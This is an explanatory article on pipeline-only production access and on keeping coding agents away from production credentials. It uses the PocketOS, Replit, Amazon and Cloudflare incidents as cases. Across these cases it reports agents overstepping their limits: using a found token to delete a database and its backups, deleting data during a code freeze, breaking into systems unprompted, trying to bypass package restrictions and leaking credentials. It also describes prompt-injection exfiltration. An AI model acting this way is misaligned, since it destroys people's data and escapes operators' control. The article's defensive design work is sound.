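# Pipeline-only production access for automated code changes

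## What pipeline-only access is and what it protects against

Pipeline-only production access is a rule that every change to production must go through a deployment pipeline, a series of automated steps that build, test and release software and log what they do. Production means the live systems and data that users depend on, as opposed to development and test copies. Under the rule, no account has standing access, which is permanent permission to act on production whether or not anyone needs it. The rule predates today's AI tools; Google's reliability engineers presented a version of it in 2019 as protection against their own typing errors and against stolen or abused accounts. It has a second use now that companies give work to coding agents, which are AI systems that edit code and run commands over many steps to complete a task.

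An automated contributor is any program that proposes or makes changes, such as a coding agent or a bot that only updates third-party libraries. An agent's operator is the person who starts or directs it.

### One change by two routes

Suppose an online shop's checkout service waits at most three seconds for the payment company to answer, and that is too short on busy days. An operator asks an agent to raise the limit to five seconds. The agent finds the setting in the repository, the shared store of the shop's code and its history, and changes it from 3 to 5 in its own working copy. It then opens a pull request, a proposed change that waits for review before anyone merges it into the shared code (GitLab, a code-hosting service, calls this a merge request). Customers can't notice any difference yet.

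Tests now run automatically. According to its published step-by-step account, Google Cloud runs them before a human looks at the code, so the reviewer sees the results alongside it. The reviewer has to be someone other than the author. In the shop, she might know something that no test covers, such as that the web server in front of checkout drops any request that takes longer than four seconds. A five-second limit would then replace one error with another. She asks for a lower limit, the agent revises the change, and she approves it. At Google Cloud, a substantial edit after approval cancels the approval, and all the tests run again before the merge.

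Merging puts the change into the shared code but not yet into production. The pipeline builds the software from the merged code and can attach provenance, a signed record of the source code and the build process. When the software is about to start, an admission check can refuse anything that does not meet policy. Google's internal system for this is Binary Authorization for Borg. The last step is a staged release. Google Cloud sends a new version to a few copies of a service, compares their health with that of unchanged copies, and pauses or reverses the release if the new copies do worse. A full rollout at Google Cloud typically takes a week. If the shop's new limit still causes trouble, the pipeline restores the previous version, which is called a rollback.

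If the same agent has a production credential (a password, key or token that the live system accepts), it can set the live value to five seconds for every customer at once with one command, before a reviewer could have opened the pull request. The agent would then be using a direct route, meaning any way to change production without passing through the reviewed pipeline. It would also be using unilateral access, which Google Cloud's *How Google protects its production services* (2024) defines as access that someone can exercise without another authorised person's approval.

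The shop has lost the tests and the review by the colleague who knew about the four-second cut-off. It has also lost most of the record, because the live system may log that some credential changed a value, but not why. The repository still holds a 3, so the next ordinary release may well undo the fix and bring back the old fault. *Production Untouched by Human Hands*, an essay by the engineer flameeyes on projects of this kind, warns about this mismatch between production and its "source of truth", which can be hard to spot. Reversing the change now depends on somebody remembering the old value, which is a nuisance for a timeout and doesn't work for a deletion.

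The worse case happened to PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, on 24 April 2026. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* describes an agent, the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, working on a routine task in staging, a rehearsal copy of production. With a single command, it deleted the company's production database and the backups stored with it. The agent had run into a credential mismatch. According to a report in the AI Incident Database (2026), it searched the code without asking, found an access token in a file unrelated to its task, and used the token to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. Crane, the founder of PocketOS, blames Cursor and Railway in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, but he is hardly a neutral witness. Some details also come from the chatbot's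 report on itself, and TechYes' *Pocketos maker says an ai agent deleted our production database* (2026) advises caution for that reason. It adds that the data was eventually recovered. The accounts still agree that the agent could read a token with the power to delete production and needed only one call to do it.

### Zero Touch Prod

Google calls the principle Zero Touch Prod. Czapiński and Wolafka (2019) presented it in *Zero Touch Prod* at SREcon, a conference for site reliability engineers (SREs), who keep large services running. Under their rule, every change to production must be made by automation with no human involved, validated beforehand by software, or made through audited emergency access. Emergency access, also called break-glass, is a logged way to act outside the normal pipeline during an incident. Czapiński and Wolafka credited the rule's wording to Seth Hettich, a former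 production lead at Google.

Validation by software means a person may still request the change, but a program checks the request before the change takes effect. A common form is the safe proxy, an intermediary that runs only permitted commands on production, logs them, and can require approval before running them.

In the talk's opening scenario, an SRE wants to shut down a service for maintenance in one cluster (a group of machines under common management) after its user traffic has gone elsewhere, but mistypes the cluster's name and stops the service in a cluster that is still serving users. Pasting the wrong command or typing the right one into the wrong window has the same result. One of the safety checks that Czapiński and Wolafka proposed blocks any command to stop a service that still has user traffic configured. This check would catch the typo without any information about what the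 engineer meant to do. Their other outage scenarios were a malicious insider (or an outsider with an SRE's stolen credentials) and a hastily written, unreviewed script in which a wildcard mistake affects every machine at once.

They also calculated why care alone is not enough. If each person with dangerous access has probability *p* of causing a major outage, then the chance of at least one outage among *n* such people is $1-(1-p)^n$. If *p* is 0.1%, that chance is slightly under 1.4% for a team of 14 and more than 75% for the 1,400 engineers who would look after a hundred services. The 0.1% is an assumption, and the formula treats people's mistakes as independent, but neither assumption is needed to conclude that the risk grows with the number of accounts that hold the access, however careful their owners are.

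Google's engineers classified a sample of post-mortems (the written reviews that follow outages) and extrapolated that the rule could have prevented or made milder about 13% of the outages in scope. Google repeats the figure in its book *Building Secure and Reliable Systems*. The estimate comes from the programme's own advocates and predates coding agents. Although it implies that the rule would not have helped with most outages, Czapiński and Wolafka put the savings well above the cost of adoption.

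Adoption of pipeline-only access has still been slow, and flameeyes calls it "mostly an aspiration". Beekley and Bird (2022) report in *How Google SREs Modify Production Resources Securely & Safely* that nobody on their Google team held standing unilateral access, and that manual access to production had fallen by half in a year. Adoption was less consistent elsewhere. *Testing Zero Touch Production Platforms and Safe Proxies* (2023), a guide by the security firm Doyensec, describes companies that each built their own tools because they could not buy any, and then interpreted the idea loosely.

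The word "automation" in the rule needs care once agents are involved. In 2019 it meant scripts and controllers with fairly predictable behaviour. Czapiński and Wolafka conceded that these go wrong too, but argued that a fault in automation needs fixing only once, whereas people join and leave a team all the time. That argument does not hold for a coding agent, which composes new commands for every task, so correcting it today guarantees little about what it will do tomorrow. Counting the agent as automation would give it the freedom that the rule took away from engineers. Malesevic and Heiser, of Google's reliability staff, instead require an agent to meet the same security and safety requirements as existing systems and humans in *AI in SRE* (2026). It is more sensible to treat the agent as the rule treats an engineer, letting it propose a change that the pipeline then carries out.

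### Three causes of harm

An agent can damage production through the same kind of honest mistake as the mistyped cluster. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reported that an agent running Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for the test one and destroyed it, and that backups restored only part of the data.

An agent can also act on hostile text. Agents read bug reports, web pages, code comments and documentation, and an outsider can plant instructions in them, an attack known as prompt injection. While fixing the timeout, the agent might read a fake customer complaint about the shop's checkout that tells it to copy the customer table to an outside address. Google's *cloud infrastructure in the agent native era* describes even a "healthy" agent as liable to send data out in response to a malicious prompt. This can happen when the operator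 means no harm and the agent is otherwise working properly.

The agent may also pursue an aim its operator did not set. According to AND Magazine's *The Intruder That Answers To No One*, roughly 700 OpenAI agents in a test of hacking skills broke into production systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, though no human had told them to.

It is often hard to tell which of these has happened. The PocketOS agent may have misunderstood what the volume held, or it may have treated finishing its task as more important than the volume's contents. It wrote an explanation afterwards, but an explanation that a language model produces on request is weak evidence of what led to the act. An access limit works without knowing the cause. If the token had been unable to delete volumes, the deletion would have failed whether the agent was confused, was following planted instructions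 or wanted the database gone. *Design for Least Privilege* (Barrett, Joyner and colleagues), a chapter of Google's book, recommends assuming that any possible bad action will happen and designing systems to limit the damage. Its examples range from typos and phished staff to "rogue software".

Most other defences work only against particular causes. Clearer labels on test and live databases help a confused agent but do nothing about planted instructions, which need something like a filter on incoming text, and that filter won't help with confusion. The access limit covers more causes, though not equally well. A confused agent whose command fails will often report the failure, while an agent determined to get a result may look for another credential. A limit with gaps will therefore stop many accidents but still fail against a persistent agent.

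Even a limit without gaps does not stop a harmful change that passes review. If the shop's reviewer has never heard of the four-second cut-off, the pipeline will deliver the faulty timeout to every customer, properly signed and logged. It will also deliver a back door disguised as a tidy-up. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported on a survey of 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies. In the previous six months, 81% had seen a production incident linked to AI coding tools. According to the survey, 35% of AI-generated code reached production before engineers fully understood it. The company behind the survey, Undo, sells debugging software, and the published figures do not separate reviewed changes from direct ones. Still, they make it implausible that reviewers reliably understand the changes they approve. When review fails,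 the pipeline still offers a staged release, a record of who approved what, and a version to go back to.

### When the contributor is a program

People make the same mistakes as agents, but more slowly. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a developer who asked an agent to test repairs on copies of his files and leave the originals alone. The test folder contained 614 Windows "junctions", which look like ordinary folders but point to another location. While cleaning up, the agent followed the junctions into his live files and deleted 48,218 of them in under two minutes. This happened on the developer's own computer, not a deployed service, but it shows why an operator watching the screen is a poor safeguard and why approval has to come before the command. *AI in SRE*, a Google white paper by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, says that an agent's error in production can spread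 further and faster than a human operator's.

The volume of changes also matters. In the formula above, *n* is no longer the number of people once each operator can run several agents all day, and the white paper describes organisations aiming for up to four times as much code. If dozens of changes have followed a faulty one, going back to the last good version also removes any bug fixes and security patches made since, which Papapanagiotou and colleagues call the Intervening Pull Request Problem. Reversing a change is still easier with a pipeline than without one, but in a busy pipeline it is harder than the timeout example suggests.

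An agent that an operator starts on their own machine commonly runs with that operator's permissions, so it can access the same files and saved passwords. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* reports a case that NordLayer, a security vendor, observed through its monitoring product. An engineer asked a coding assistant to examine some proposed changes, and the project's instructions pointed it to a GitLab access token in a configuration file that also held production passwords. In ten separate sessions over three weeks, the assistant read the whole file and sent its contents to an external AI service. The exposed credentials could provide a way around the pipeline's safeguards, including the review that the engineer wanted help with.

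Papapanagiotou and colleagues therefore rule out agents that work with their developers' standing credentials. They want each agent to have its own identity, known as a service account, and to receive permissions only on demand. A separate identity makes the logs more accurate, because actions an agent takes under a borrowed identity are logged as the operator's. It does not by itself prevent the agent from reaching production directly. If the agent can still read the operator's saved credentials, it can use whatever standing access the operator has kept.

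## Listing every route by which a change reaches production

A pipeline-only rule with gaps stops many accidents, but closing the gaps requires a list of them. Engineers can usually describe their pipeline from memory. Routes that bypass it are harder to name because many don't look like deployment. For example, a product manager changes production by switching on a new checkout page from a web dashboard, and a support engineer does so by correcting a customer's address in the live database.

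The list needs four facts about each route: who can use it, whether anything enforces review, what is logged, and how the team could close the route or send it through the pipeline. Users include programs, so an agent that runs under its operator's login is listed for every route the operator can use. According to Hindustan Times' *Amazon AWS CEO Matt Garman says better engineering, not a ‘kill switch’*, Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, argued in November 2026 that an agent should have at most its operator's permissions and often far fewer.

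Enforcement means that the system refuses an unreviewed change. A team where everyone asks a colleague first has a good habit. New staff pick it up within weeks, but a coding agent won't follow it unless somebody writes it into the agent's instructions, and even then it may not.

The team can find most routes by combining two searches. In the first, it lists every account, key and token and notes what each can change. In the second, it takes a month of changes from the production systems' logs and matches each one to a pipeline run. Any change without a match came by a direct route. If a system keeps no log, the team can compare its live settings with those in the repository.

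### Application code and third-party packages

Application code usually has the best protection. Anyone with write access to the repository can propose a change, and the code host can block the merge until someone approves it. The repository records the edit, its author and its reviewer, and the pipeline records the release. Gaps remain where administrators can skip the approval, or where an engineer can build the software on a laptop and upload the result. The team can close these gaps by applying the merge rule to administrators and allowing only the pipeline to deploy.

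Third-party packages are code that outsiders publish and a company builds into its own software. Suppose the shop's build file asks for "any version 4" of a payment library. When the publisher releases version 4.3, the next build includes it without a pull request. A lock file prevents this by listing the exact version and a digital fingerprint of every package, so an update requires an edit that somebody has to approve. Few reviewers read the new library code, but the team at least decides when the update happens. The team also has to stop agents from fetching packages some other way. In an experiment AWS described, an agent tried to bypass restrictions to get a package it needed for a build, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Coding Tools at AWS re:Invent, Including Bug-Finding Project C2*. Attackers can also get in through the build system, so it needs its own protection.

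Third-party scripts on web pages are easy to miss. A customer's browser often loads an analytics or advertising script directly from another company's server, and that company can change the script at any time without the change appearing in the shop's repository. The shop can serve its own reviewed copy instead, or leave such scripts off the checkout page.

### Configuration and feature flags

Configuration consists of the values that software reads while it runs, like the three-second payment timeout. If the values are in the repository, an edit gets the same review as code. Many companies keep them in a separate store that running services check every few seconds, and often any engineer can edit the store. Its log typically records the new value, the account that made the change and the time, but not the reason. To bring this route into the pipeline, the team keeps the master copy in the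 repository and gives only the pipeline's account permission to write to the store.

A feature flag is a switch in running software that turns a function on or off, for everyone or for chosen customers, without a new release. Product managers and support staff often use flags too, through a dashboard that records who switched what, but requiring approval is usually an optional setting. Teams like flags because they can turn off a faulty feature within seconds, and a full review would remove that advantage. A common compromise is to let staff turn a feature off at once but require approval to turn one on, which is then done for a few customers at a time.

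### Database migrations and direct queries

A database migration is a script that changes a database's structure, for instance by adding a column for delivery notes. Engineers normally keep migrations in the repository, so they get the same review and leave the same record as code. A rollback restores the old software but not data that a migration deleted, so careful teams stop using a column in one release and delete it in another some weeks later.

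A direct database query skips all of this. Anyone with the database password can type a command that changes live records, and if the command does not specify which rows to change, it will change every row. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, does not log the text of successful queries by default, so there may be no record of what was run. Since people need to look at live data far more often than they need to change it, the team can give them read-only accounts and have them submit each change as a script. A colleague reviews the script, then the pipeline runs it and cancels it if it changes more rows than its author predicted.

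### Infrastructure, consoles and hosting providers

Infrastructure definitions are files that describe the servers, networks and databases a company rents. A tool such as Terraform compares the files with what exists and makes the changes needed to match them. A small edit can do a lot of damage, because renaming a database in the file may cause the tool to delete the old one and create an empty one. The reviewer should therefore see the tool's planned actions as well as the edited file. An engineer whose laptop holds cloud credentials can also run the tool on unreviewed files, and only the cloud provider's log will show it. If only the pipeline holds those credentials, it can carry out exactly the plan the reviewer saw.

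Network settings belong on the list too, even when a program writes them. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for other companies' websites, reported that in January 2026 an error in an automated routing policy caused a router in Miami to leak routing information to other networks.

A cloud console is a website where customers manage rented machines. Command-line tools do the same through typed commands, which suits agents well. Changes made either way bypass the repository, but the provider's log normally records the account and the action, so this route is easier to audit than a direct query. Most staff can work with read-only access to the console and use emergency access for rare exceptions.

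Smaller hosting companies and domain registrars have their own interfaces, which teams forget because nobody logs in for months. The tokens for these services may grant far more access than any one task needs, as PocketOS discovered. If a provider offers no narrower tokens, the team can put a safe proxy in front of the provider's interface and keep backups with a different company.

### Requests to someone with more access

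An agent without access can still ask for a change. It may tell its operator to paste a command into a terminal, or pass the task to another agent that has broader permissions. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that uses its authority on behalf of a requester who has none. The log then shows the operator or second agent as the source of the change, with no record of the agent that requested it.

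A team can't close this route completely, because people and agents have to exchange requests to get work done, but it can make the route much less dangerous. If the colleague who receives the request has no standing access either, she can only open a pull request. An agent that takes requests from other agents should act with the requester's permissions and log the requester's name.

### A worked inventory

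The table below lists the routes for the shop with the payment timeout. The shop rents its database from a hosting company and runs its website in a separate cloud account. The ranking depends only on how much damage one action could do, given how many customers it would affect and whether the shop could undo it.

| Rank | Route | Who can use it today | Avoids review? | What the log keeps | Worst result of one action |
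|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hosting company's interface | Anyone, or any agent, that can read a shared settings file | **Yes** | The token and the command | Deletes the customer database and its backups |
| 2 | Request to a colleague or agent with more access | Anyone | **Yes** | The colleague's name only | Whatever the colleague can do, including the deletion above |
| 3 | Direct database query | Six engineers who share a password | **Yes** | The connection, not the query | Overwrites every order, with no copy of today's |
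| 4 | Third-party packages | Each package's publisher | **Yes**, where the build accepts a range of versions | The version in each build | Copies card details from every checkout |
| 5 | Cloud console and command line | Four engineers | **Yes** | Account, action and time | Makes stored invoices public |
| 6 | Database migration | Any engineer, by pull request | No | Script, approval and run | Deletes a column that a rollback can't restore |
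| 7 | Infrastructure definitions | Any engineer, by pull request; four from a laptop | **Partly** | File history; laptop runs appear only in the cloud log | Takes the site offline for hours |
| 8 | Configuration store | Every engineer | **Yes** | New value, account and time | Breaks checkout for everyone within seconds |
| 9 | Feature flags | Engineers and product managers | **Yes** | Who switched what, and when | Shows an unfinished checkout to everyone |
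| 10 | Application code | Any engineer, by pull request | No | Edit, approval and release | Sends a faulty version to a few customers before the pipeline stops it |

Seven of the ten routes avoid review, and so does an eighth when an engineer runs the tool from a laptop. The shop has put most of its effort into the last route listed. Fixing the first would take perhaps a day and involve moving the token out of the shared file and setting up backups with another company. Moving the token would also reduce the damage possible through the second route, because fewer colleagues would hold it.

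The ranking leaves out how often people use each route. The shop's engineers might use the hosting company's interface twice a year and the configuration store every day. Configuration ranks eighth because a wrong value is usually quick to correct, but over a year it may well cause more outages than any route ranked above it.

### Amazon's retail outages of March 2026

Amazon's shopping site had serious outages on 2 and 5 March 2026. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, counts four high-severity incidents in a single week, including a six-hour failure on 5 March that kept shoppers from checking out or seeing account information and prices. Business Insider, which saw internal documents, reported that a single operator had been able to deploy a configuration change outside the formal change process. The system therefore did not enforce the process for that change.

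Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the site's infrastructure, responded with a 90-day "code safety reset". According to NDTV, which cites Business Insider, the reset covers 335 "Tier-1" systems that directly affect shoppers, and engineers must get two reviews and document a change before they deploy it. Roytburg, citing CNBC, adds that Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shopping site. A second reviewer helps prevent honest mistakes, but a review rule would not by itself stop an operator who was already working outside the formal process. To stop that operator, the tool that carries out the change has to block it when the approvals are missing.

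How much AI contributed to the outages is disputed. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) carried a Financial Times story about a briefing note for an internal meeting. The note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a "trend of incidents". Roytburg writes that the Financial Times saw two versions of the note and that the reference to AI was missing from the later one. Amazon replied that only one incident had involved an AI tool and none had involved AI-written code, and it noted that the newspaper had corrected some of its first claims. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the meeting was a regular weekly review. Slashdot's *Amazon Disputes Report an AWS Service Was Taken Down* records that Amazon had also blamed "misconfigured access controls", not AI, for a December 2025 AWS interruption that the Financial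 Times linked to Amazon's coding agent Kiro.

Amazon also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools. This does not contradict the reports of a reset, because the two reviews, as NDTV describes them, depend on which system an engineer is changing, not which tools they used.

In the one incident that involved AI, according to Amazon's statement, an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon describes the cause as "unrelated to AI", which understates the tool's role. Its other explanation, that its systems let one team's error spread further than it should have, is more convincing. The AI tool could contribute to the incident without access to production because an engineer with access acted on its advice.

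The 90 days ended in June, and Amazon does not appear to have said publicly whether the rules lapsed or became permanent. It has kept encouraging its engineers to use AI. In October, Terkowitz (2026) published a memo in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* that tells them to bring AI into their daily work as soon as possible. The memo acknowledges that counting code changes or AI usage could do harm if managers turned the counts into targets.

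### Why configuration needs staged release

Even a change that follows the rules can do great damage if it reaches every machine at once, as Cloudflare's outages in late 2025 showed. On 18 November, Cloudflare's engineers changed the permissions on a database. A program queried this database every five minutes to produce a file that helps Cloudflare's machines tell bots from human visitors. After the permission change, the query returned duplicate rows, and the file more than doubled in size. The software reading the file could hold 200 entries and normally used about 60, and it crashed when the new file exceeded the limit (Cloudflare, 2025). Visitors to customers' sites began to see errors at 11:20 UTC, and most traffic was not flowing again until 14:30.

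No person wrote or approved that file. The program that produced it was an automated contributor whose output went to the whole network, and no reviewer could have kept up with a new version every five minutes. The engineers were careful to apply the permission change to the database machines gradually, but this could not protect customers while the file it affected still went everywhere at once. The gradual release also made the fault harder to diagnose. The query sometimes ran on an updated machine and sometimes on an old one, so the network alternated between good and bad files and kept recovering and failing again. The team at first suspected an attack.

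The outage on 5 December involved two related changes, one released gradually and one immediately. To protect customers from a security hole in React, a web framework, Cloudflare needed its firewall to hold more of each incoming request in memory. According to Cloudflare (2025), engineers released the larger memory limit gradually and noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle it. Customers did not depend on the tool, so the engineers switched it off through the global configuration system, which sends a change to every server within seconds. Switching it off exposed a bug that had been in the code for years, and customers who accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic were affected for 25 minutes.

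The change had reached the whole network by 08:48, a minute after it went out, and nobody could have stopped it halfway. Cloudflare declared an incident at 08:50 after automated alerts. The engineers had followed their standard procedure for switching off a rule, but nobody had applied it to a rule of this type before. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* called the change "seemingly innocent". That description is fair, and it is a reason for caution about letting staff turn off feature flags without checks.

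Cloudflare already released its software in stages, much as Google Cloud does. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a repair plan published on 19 December, describes how a new version goes first to the company's own employees, then to customers on the free plan, and then to a growing share of everyone else. The team that owns a service decides in advance which measurements indicate failure, how fast the release proceeds, and what happens if it goes wrong. Cloudflare had not released configuration in stages because speed is useful against attackers, who change their methods quickly. In the plan, Cloudflare concedes that near-instant changes are "rarely necessary" and promises to release configuration the same way as code by the end of March 2026.

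The shop could do this on a small scale. If it runs checkout on 50 servers and sends the new timeout to one of them first, a bad value affects about 2% of customers. The pipeline compares that server's failed payments with those on the other 49 and continues the rollout only if the results are similar. This takes time and catches only faults that affect the chosen measurements. A wrong delivery charge, for example, would not raise the number of failed payments.

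Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) announced on 1 May that the work was complete, a month after the target. A new component, Snapstone, packages a configuration change, releases it in steps and reverses it if the measurements worsen. Teams choose what goes into a package, such as a data file like November's or a switch like December's. Machines also now reject a file they can't read and keep using the last good one. Cloudflare maintains that the completed work would have avoided both outages. The company is judging its own repair, but the claim is plausible because the errors appeared as soon as each change arrived, so releasing it to a small group of machines first would have revealed them. The new method covers internal configuration changes "in most cases", so some routes presumably still release changes immediately.

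An accident during Code Orange exposed a further problem. Some customers bring their own internet addresses to Cloudflare, which announces them to other networks. Staff used to remove these addresses by hand when a customer asked, and as part of Code Orange, engineers wrote a program to do it instead. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes its first run. The program was supposed to request only the address blocks awaiting deletion, but it left the filter's value empty, so the server returned every block and the program started to delete them all. It withdrew about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks in 50 minutes before an engineer found it and shut it down. Full recovery took until 23:03, more than four hours later, because some customers had also lost the settings attached to their addresses.

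The damage stopped at a quarter of the blocks because the program did not remove them all at once. Engineers had reviewed and merged its code two weeks earlier, but their tests had not covered the program acting without a customer's request. A team that replaces a manual route with a program therefore needs a new row for the program in its inventory, since approving the code does not mean approving every deletion the program will later make. Tuber and Trumic plan a circuit breaker, an automatic stop for changes that happen too fast or too broadly. If the shop had a nightly job that normally removed about 20 closed accounts, the job could halt at 100 and wait for someone to look.

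## Removing production credentials from agents and their operators

Most of the direct routes in the shop's inventory require a credential. The hosting company's interface needs a token, the database needs a password and the cloud console needs a login. An agent can't use those routes if it has no credentials and can't borrow any, whatever it has misunderstood or read. The team has to take credentials away from operators too, or their agents will borrow them.

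### Whose identity the agent uses

Every request to a live system arrives under an identity, which the system uses to decide what to allow and which name to log. In *Zero risk isn't the job*, Clinton (2026) sorts agents by identity and describes how Anthropic, where he is deputy head of security, runs its own agents. His account is self-reported and Anthropic sells some of the products he mentions, so the account is better evidence that the design is workable than of how well it performs.

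A service account that does a single job and has no person's identity attached is at one end of Clinton's range. His example is an agent that helps with security incidents. When an alert comes in, the agent opens a Slack channel, adds the right people and later drafts the post-mortem. It can read production logs (which hold no personal data), post messages and create documents. It can't edit or delete anything, change permissions or contact outside addresses. A separate account keeps the logs accurate and lets the security team shut the agent off without locking anyone out. Because a program can't be held responsible for its mistakes, the company should name an owner when it creates the account.

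At the other end, the agent uses a person's credentials while that person sits at the keyboard. Clinton holds the employee accountable for the outcome, as for anything else done with her login, which is reasonable while she can follow each step. The weakness is that the agent gets all the permissions she has for her whole job to do one task. If the engineer who wants the payment timeout changed can also restore databases, her agent can overwrite a database.

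Delegated identity falls between the two. An agent uses a person's identity in systems that the person isn't watching. Suppose an engineer at the shop asks an agent to clear out old test data and then goes home. Overnight, working under her name, the agent deletes a table that the finance team needs. The log lists her as the user who deleted it. She asked for the clean-up, but she didn't choose that table and was asleep when it was deleted. Her manager could plausibly blame her, the team that supplied the agent, or whoever gave her access to finance tables. Clinton warns that such ambiguity makes incidents impossible to explain.

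When an engineer runs a clean-up program with her own credentials, the program inherits her permission to delete finance tables. The company gave her that permission relying on her judgement, and nobody decided that the program should have it too. A yearly review of access rights would not catch the problem, because the permissions are right for the engineer.

Some agents have to act for a person, such as one that answers someone's email. The company can still give the agent its own identity, log both the agent and the operator who made the request, and allow only actions that both are permitted to take. If an engineer is allowed to delete any table but the clean-up agent is allowed to delete only test data, the agent cannot delete the finance table, even at the engineer's request. This is a stricter version of Garman's rule that an agent should have at most its operator's permissions.

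An account with narrow permissions limits what an agent can do directly, but the agent may still find new uses for that account. In November 2025, Anthropic moved its incident agent from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5 and, according to Clinton, changed nothing else. During an incident, the agent found the cause in an error report before any engineer arrived. It then messaged a second agent that could write code and asked it for a fix. The second agent opened a pull request, and a person reviewed the change before it went to production.

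Nobody had planned for this request to another agent with more access, the second route in the shop's inventory. It did no harm because the second agent could only propose changes. If that agent had been able to deploy, the same message would have changed production while nobody was awake to see it. Clinton concludes that a company should limit access and actions rather than rely on what it believes a model cannot do.

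### An isolated machine with no secrets

The shop can now give the timeout task to an agent with its own identity. The agent should work on a temporary isolated machine, usually a virtual machine (a simulated computer), which the company creates for one task and then deletes. This machine holds a copy of the repository, the build tools and some invented orders for testing, but not the engineer's files, browser sessions or saved logins. If the agent deletes the wrong folder, the original is unaffected.

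Anthropic's figures suggest that agents can be useful without access to production systems, although teams sometimes object that they would be of little use. Clinton reports that, as of July 2026, an internal agent wrote more than half of the code in Anthropic's pull requests. He says the company can do this safely mainly because the agent works on temporary virtual machines separated from production keys and accounts, and because a person reviews each change before it lands.

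Isolation achieves little if somebody copies a production secret onto the machine. Clinton's rule is that the agent's environment "should never hold a credential worth stealing". Passwords and tokens turn up in settings files, scripts and the old versions of files that a repository keeps. Deleting a token from the current file leaves it in the history, so the team has to cancel the token and issue a new one. A rented machine may also have its own credentials, because cloud providers let customers attach permissions that every program on the machine can use. The team should attach none that give access to production.

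Production credentials also need to be removed from engineers' laptops, since many agents will keep running there. Clinton considers Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and the company's browser agent riskier than its more restricted products. An agent could delete a production resource through an engineer's browser or the command-line tool she uses to manage the cloud. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, goes further in TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*, arguing that engineers should generally not be able to run commands in production at all, with or without AI. If the shop's engineers have no standing access, their agents can't inherit it. Engineers can get temporary access in an emergency, and the pipeline deploys with its own credentials.

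### Permitted calls and outbound connections

An agent with no credentials can't read an error log or open a pull request, but an intermediary like the safe proxy can make such calls for it. The agent sends its request without a credential, and the proxy checks it against a list of permitted calls. If it finds a match, the proxy adds the credential, forwards the call and returns the answer. According to Clinton, Anthropic's assistant Claude Cowork uses such a proxy to reach connected services when it runs on the company's servers.

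A proxy that adds credentials to an agent's requests keeps the agent from leaking them, because the agent never receives them, but the agent can still misuse any call the proxy permits. If the proxy adds an administrator's password to every request, it protects only the password. Clinton advises a company that fears losing its database to remove the delete action from the agent's tools, and he claims that an agent will never attempt an action missing from its list. This may be true of an agent that has only those tools, but an agent with a command line can compose its own calls, so the proxy has to refuse the deletion too.

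The agent must also be unable to bypass the proxy. A network rule can block every connection from the agent's machine except those through the proxy, which connects only to approved destinations. The agent must not be able to change this rule. For the timeout task, the agent needs to reach the code host and the shop's own store of approved packages. It doesn't need the hosting company's interface, so the proxy would block calls to it even if the agent found a forgotten token.

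Clinton calls this limit the strongest control against prompt injection. A fake customer complaint can still cause the agent to try to send the customer table to an outside address, but the connection will fail. Some approved sites let anyone open an account, and an attacker can collect data there, so Clinton overstates the protection when he writes that the agent has nowhere attacker-controlled to send anything. The shop can reduce this risk by keeping the list of approved sites short and customer data off the agent's machine.

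### Separate accounts, narrow tokens and surviving backups

The agent needs a test system to try out its change, and that system should be in a different account from production, with different credentials. Clear names are not enough, because if one password opens both databases, a command with one wrong word can reach the live one. With separate accounts, the live database rejects the test password. The agent in Antipov's report mistook a live database for a test one, and separate accounts could have made that mistake harmless.

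Agents do need access to an outside provider for some jobs, such as managing the web addresses of the shop's test site. The token for this job needs to be limited to address changes, so the agent can't delete the test site's storage, and to the test site, so it can't send the live shop's customers to the wrong page. A short lifetime also helps, because an agent can't use a one-hour token that it finds a month later.

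Providers don't always let customers limit both where a token works and what it can do there. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, describes the token scopes at Railway, the hosting company that PocketOS used. A token can cover a customer's whole account, one workspace or one project, and a project token can cover a single environment such as staging. Abdelwahab mentions no restriction on what a token can do within its scope. Railway also has a login system for outside apps, in which the user grants specific permissions.

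Any of these controls can fail, so the shop needs backups that the same token can't delete. The backups should be kept in another account, preferably with another company, and the live system should be able to add a backup but not remove one. Some providers also delay deletion, which gives the customer time to notice a mistake and reverse it. The shop should practise restoring its backups, because one that nobody has restored may be incomplete.

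Alexey Grigorev, who founded the online course site DataTalks.Club, adopted several of these measures after an accident. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) recounts how he used Claude Code to build a new website on infrastructure shared with the course platform. The agent mistakenly created duplicate resources and, while trying to delete them, also deleted the platform's production database. AWS restored the data within 24 hours. Grigorev then set up more backups in more places, daily restore tests and deletion protection, a setting that makes the provider refuse to delete a resource. He did not change the agent itself. Deletion protection works against accidents, but an agent with permission to change the setting can turn it off first. Backups don't help with a leak, because restoring the customer table doesn't retrieve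 a copy already sent to a stranger.

### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for people who work in business software. In July 2025 he spent nine days building an app for it on Replit, a service where users describe the software they want and an agent writes and runs it. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the live system. After some database queries returned empty results, the agent ran commands that deleted the database. SaaStr lost records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

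Replit gave each app one database, which served both the developer's experiments and the published version. Permission to develop the app therefore also let the agent destroy the app's data, without searching for a password or getting past any barrier. SaaStr admitted that its team had never imagined this.

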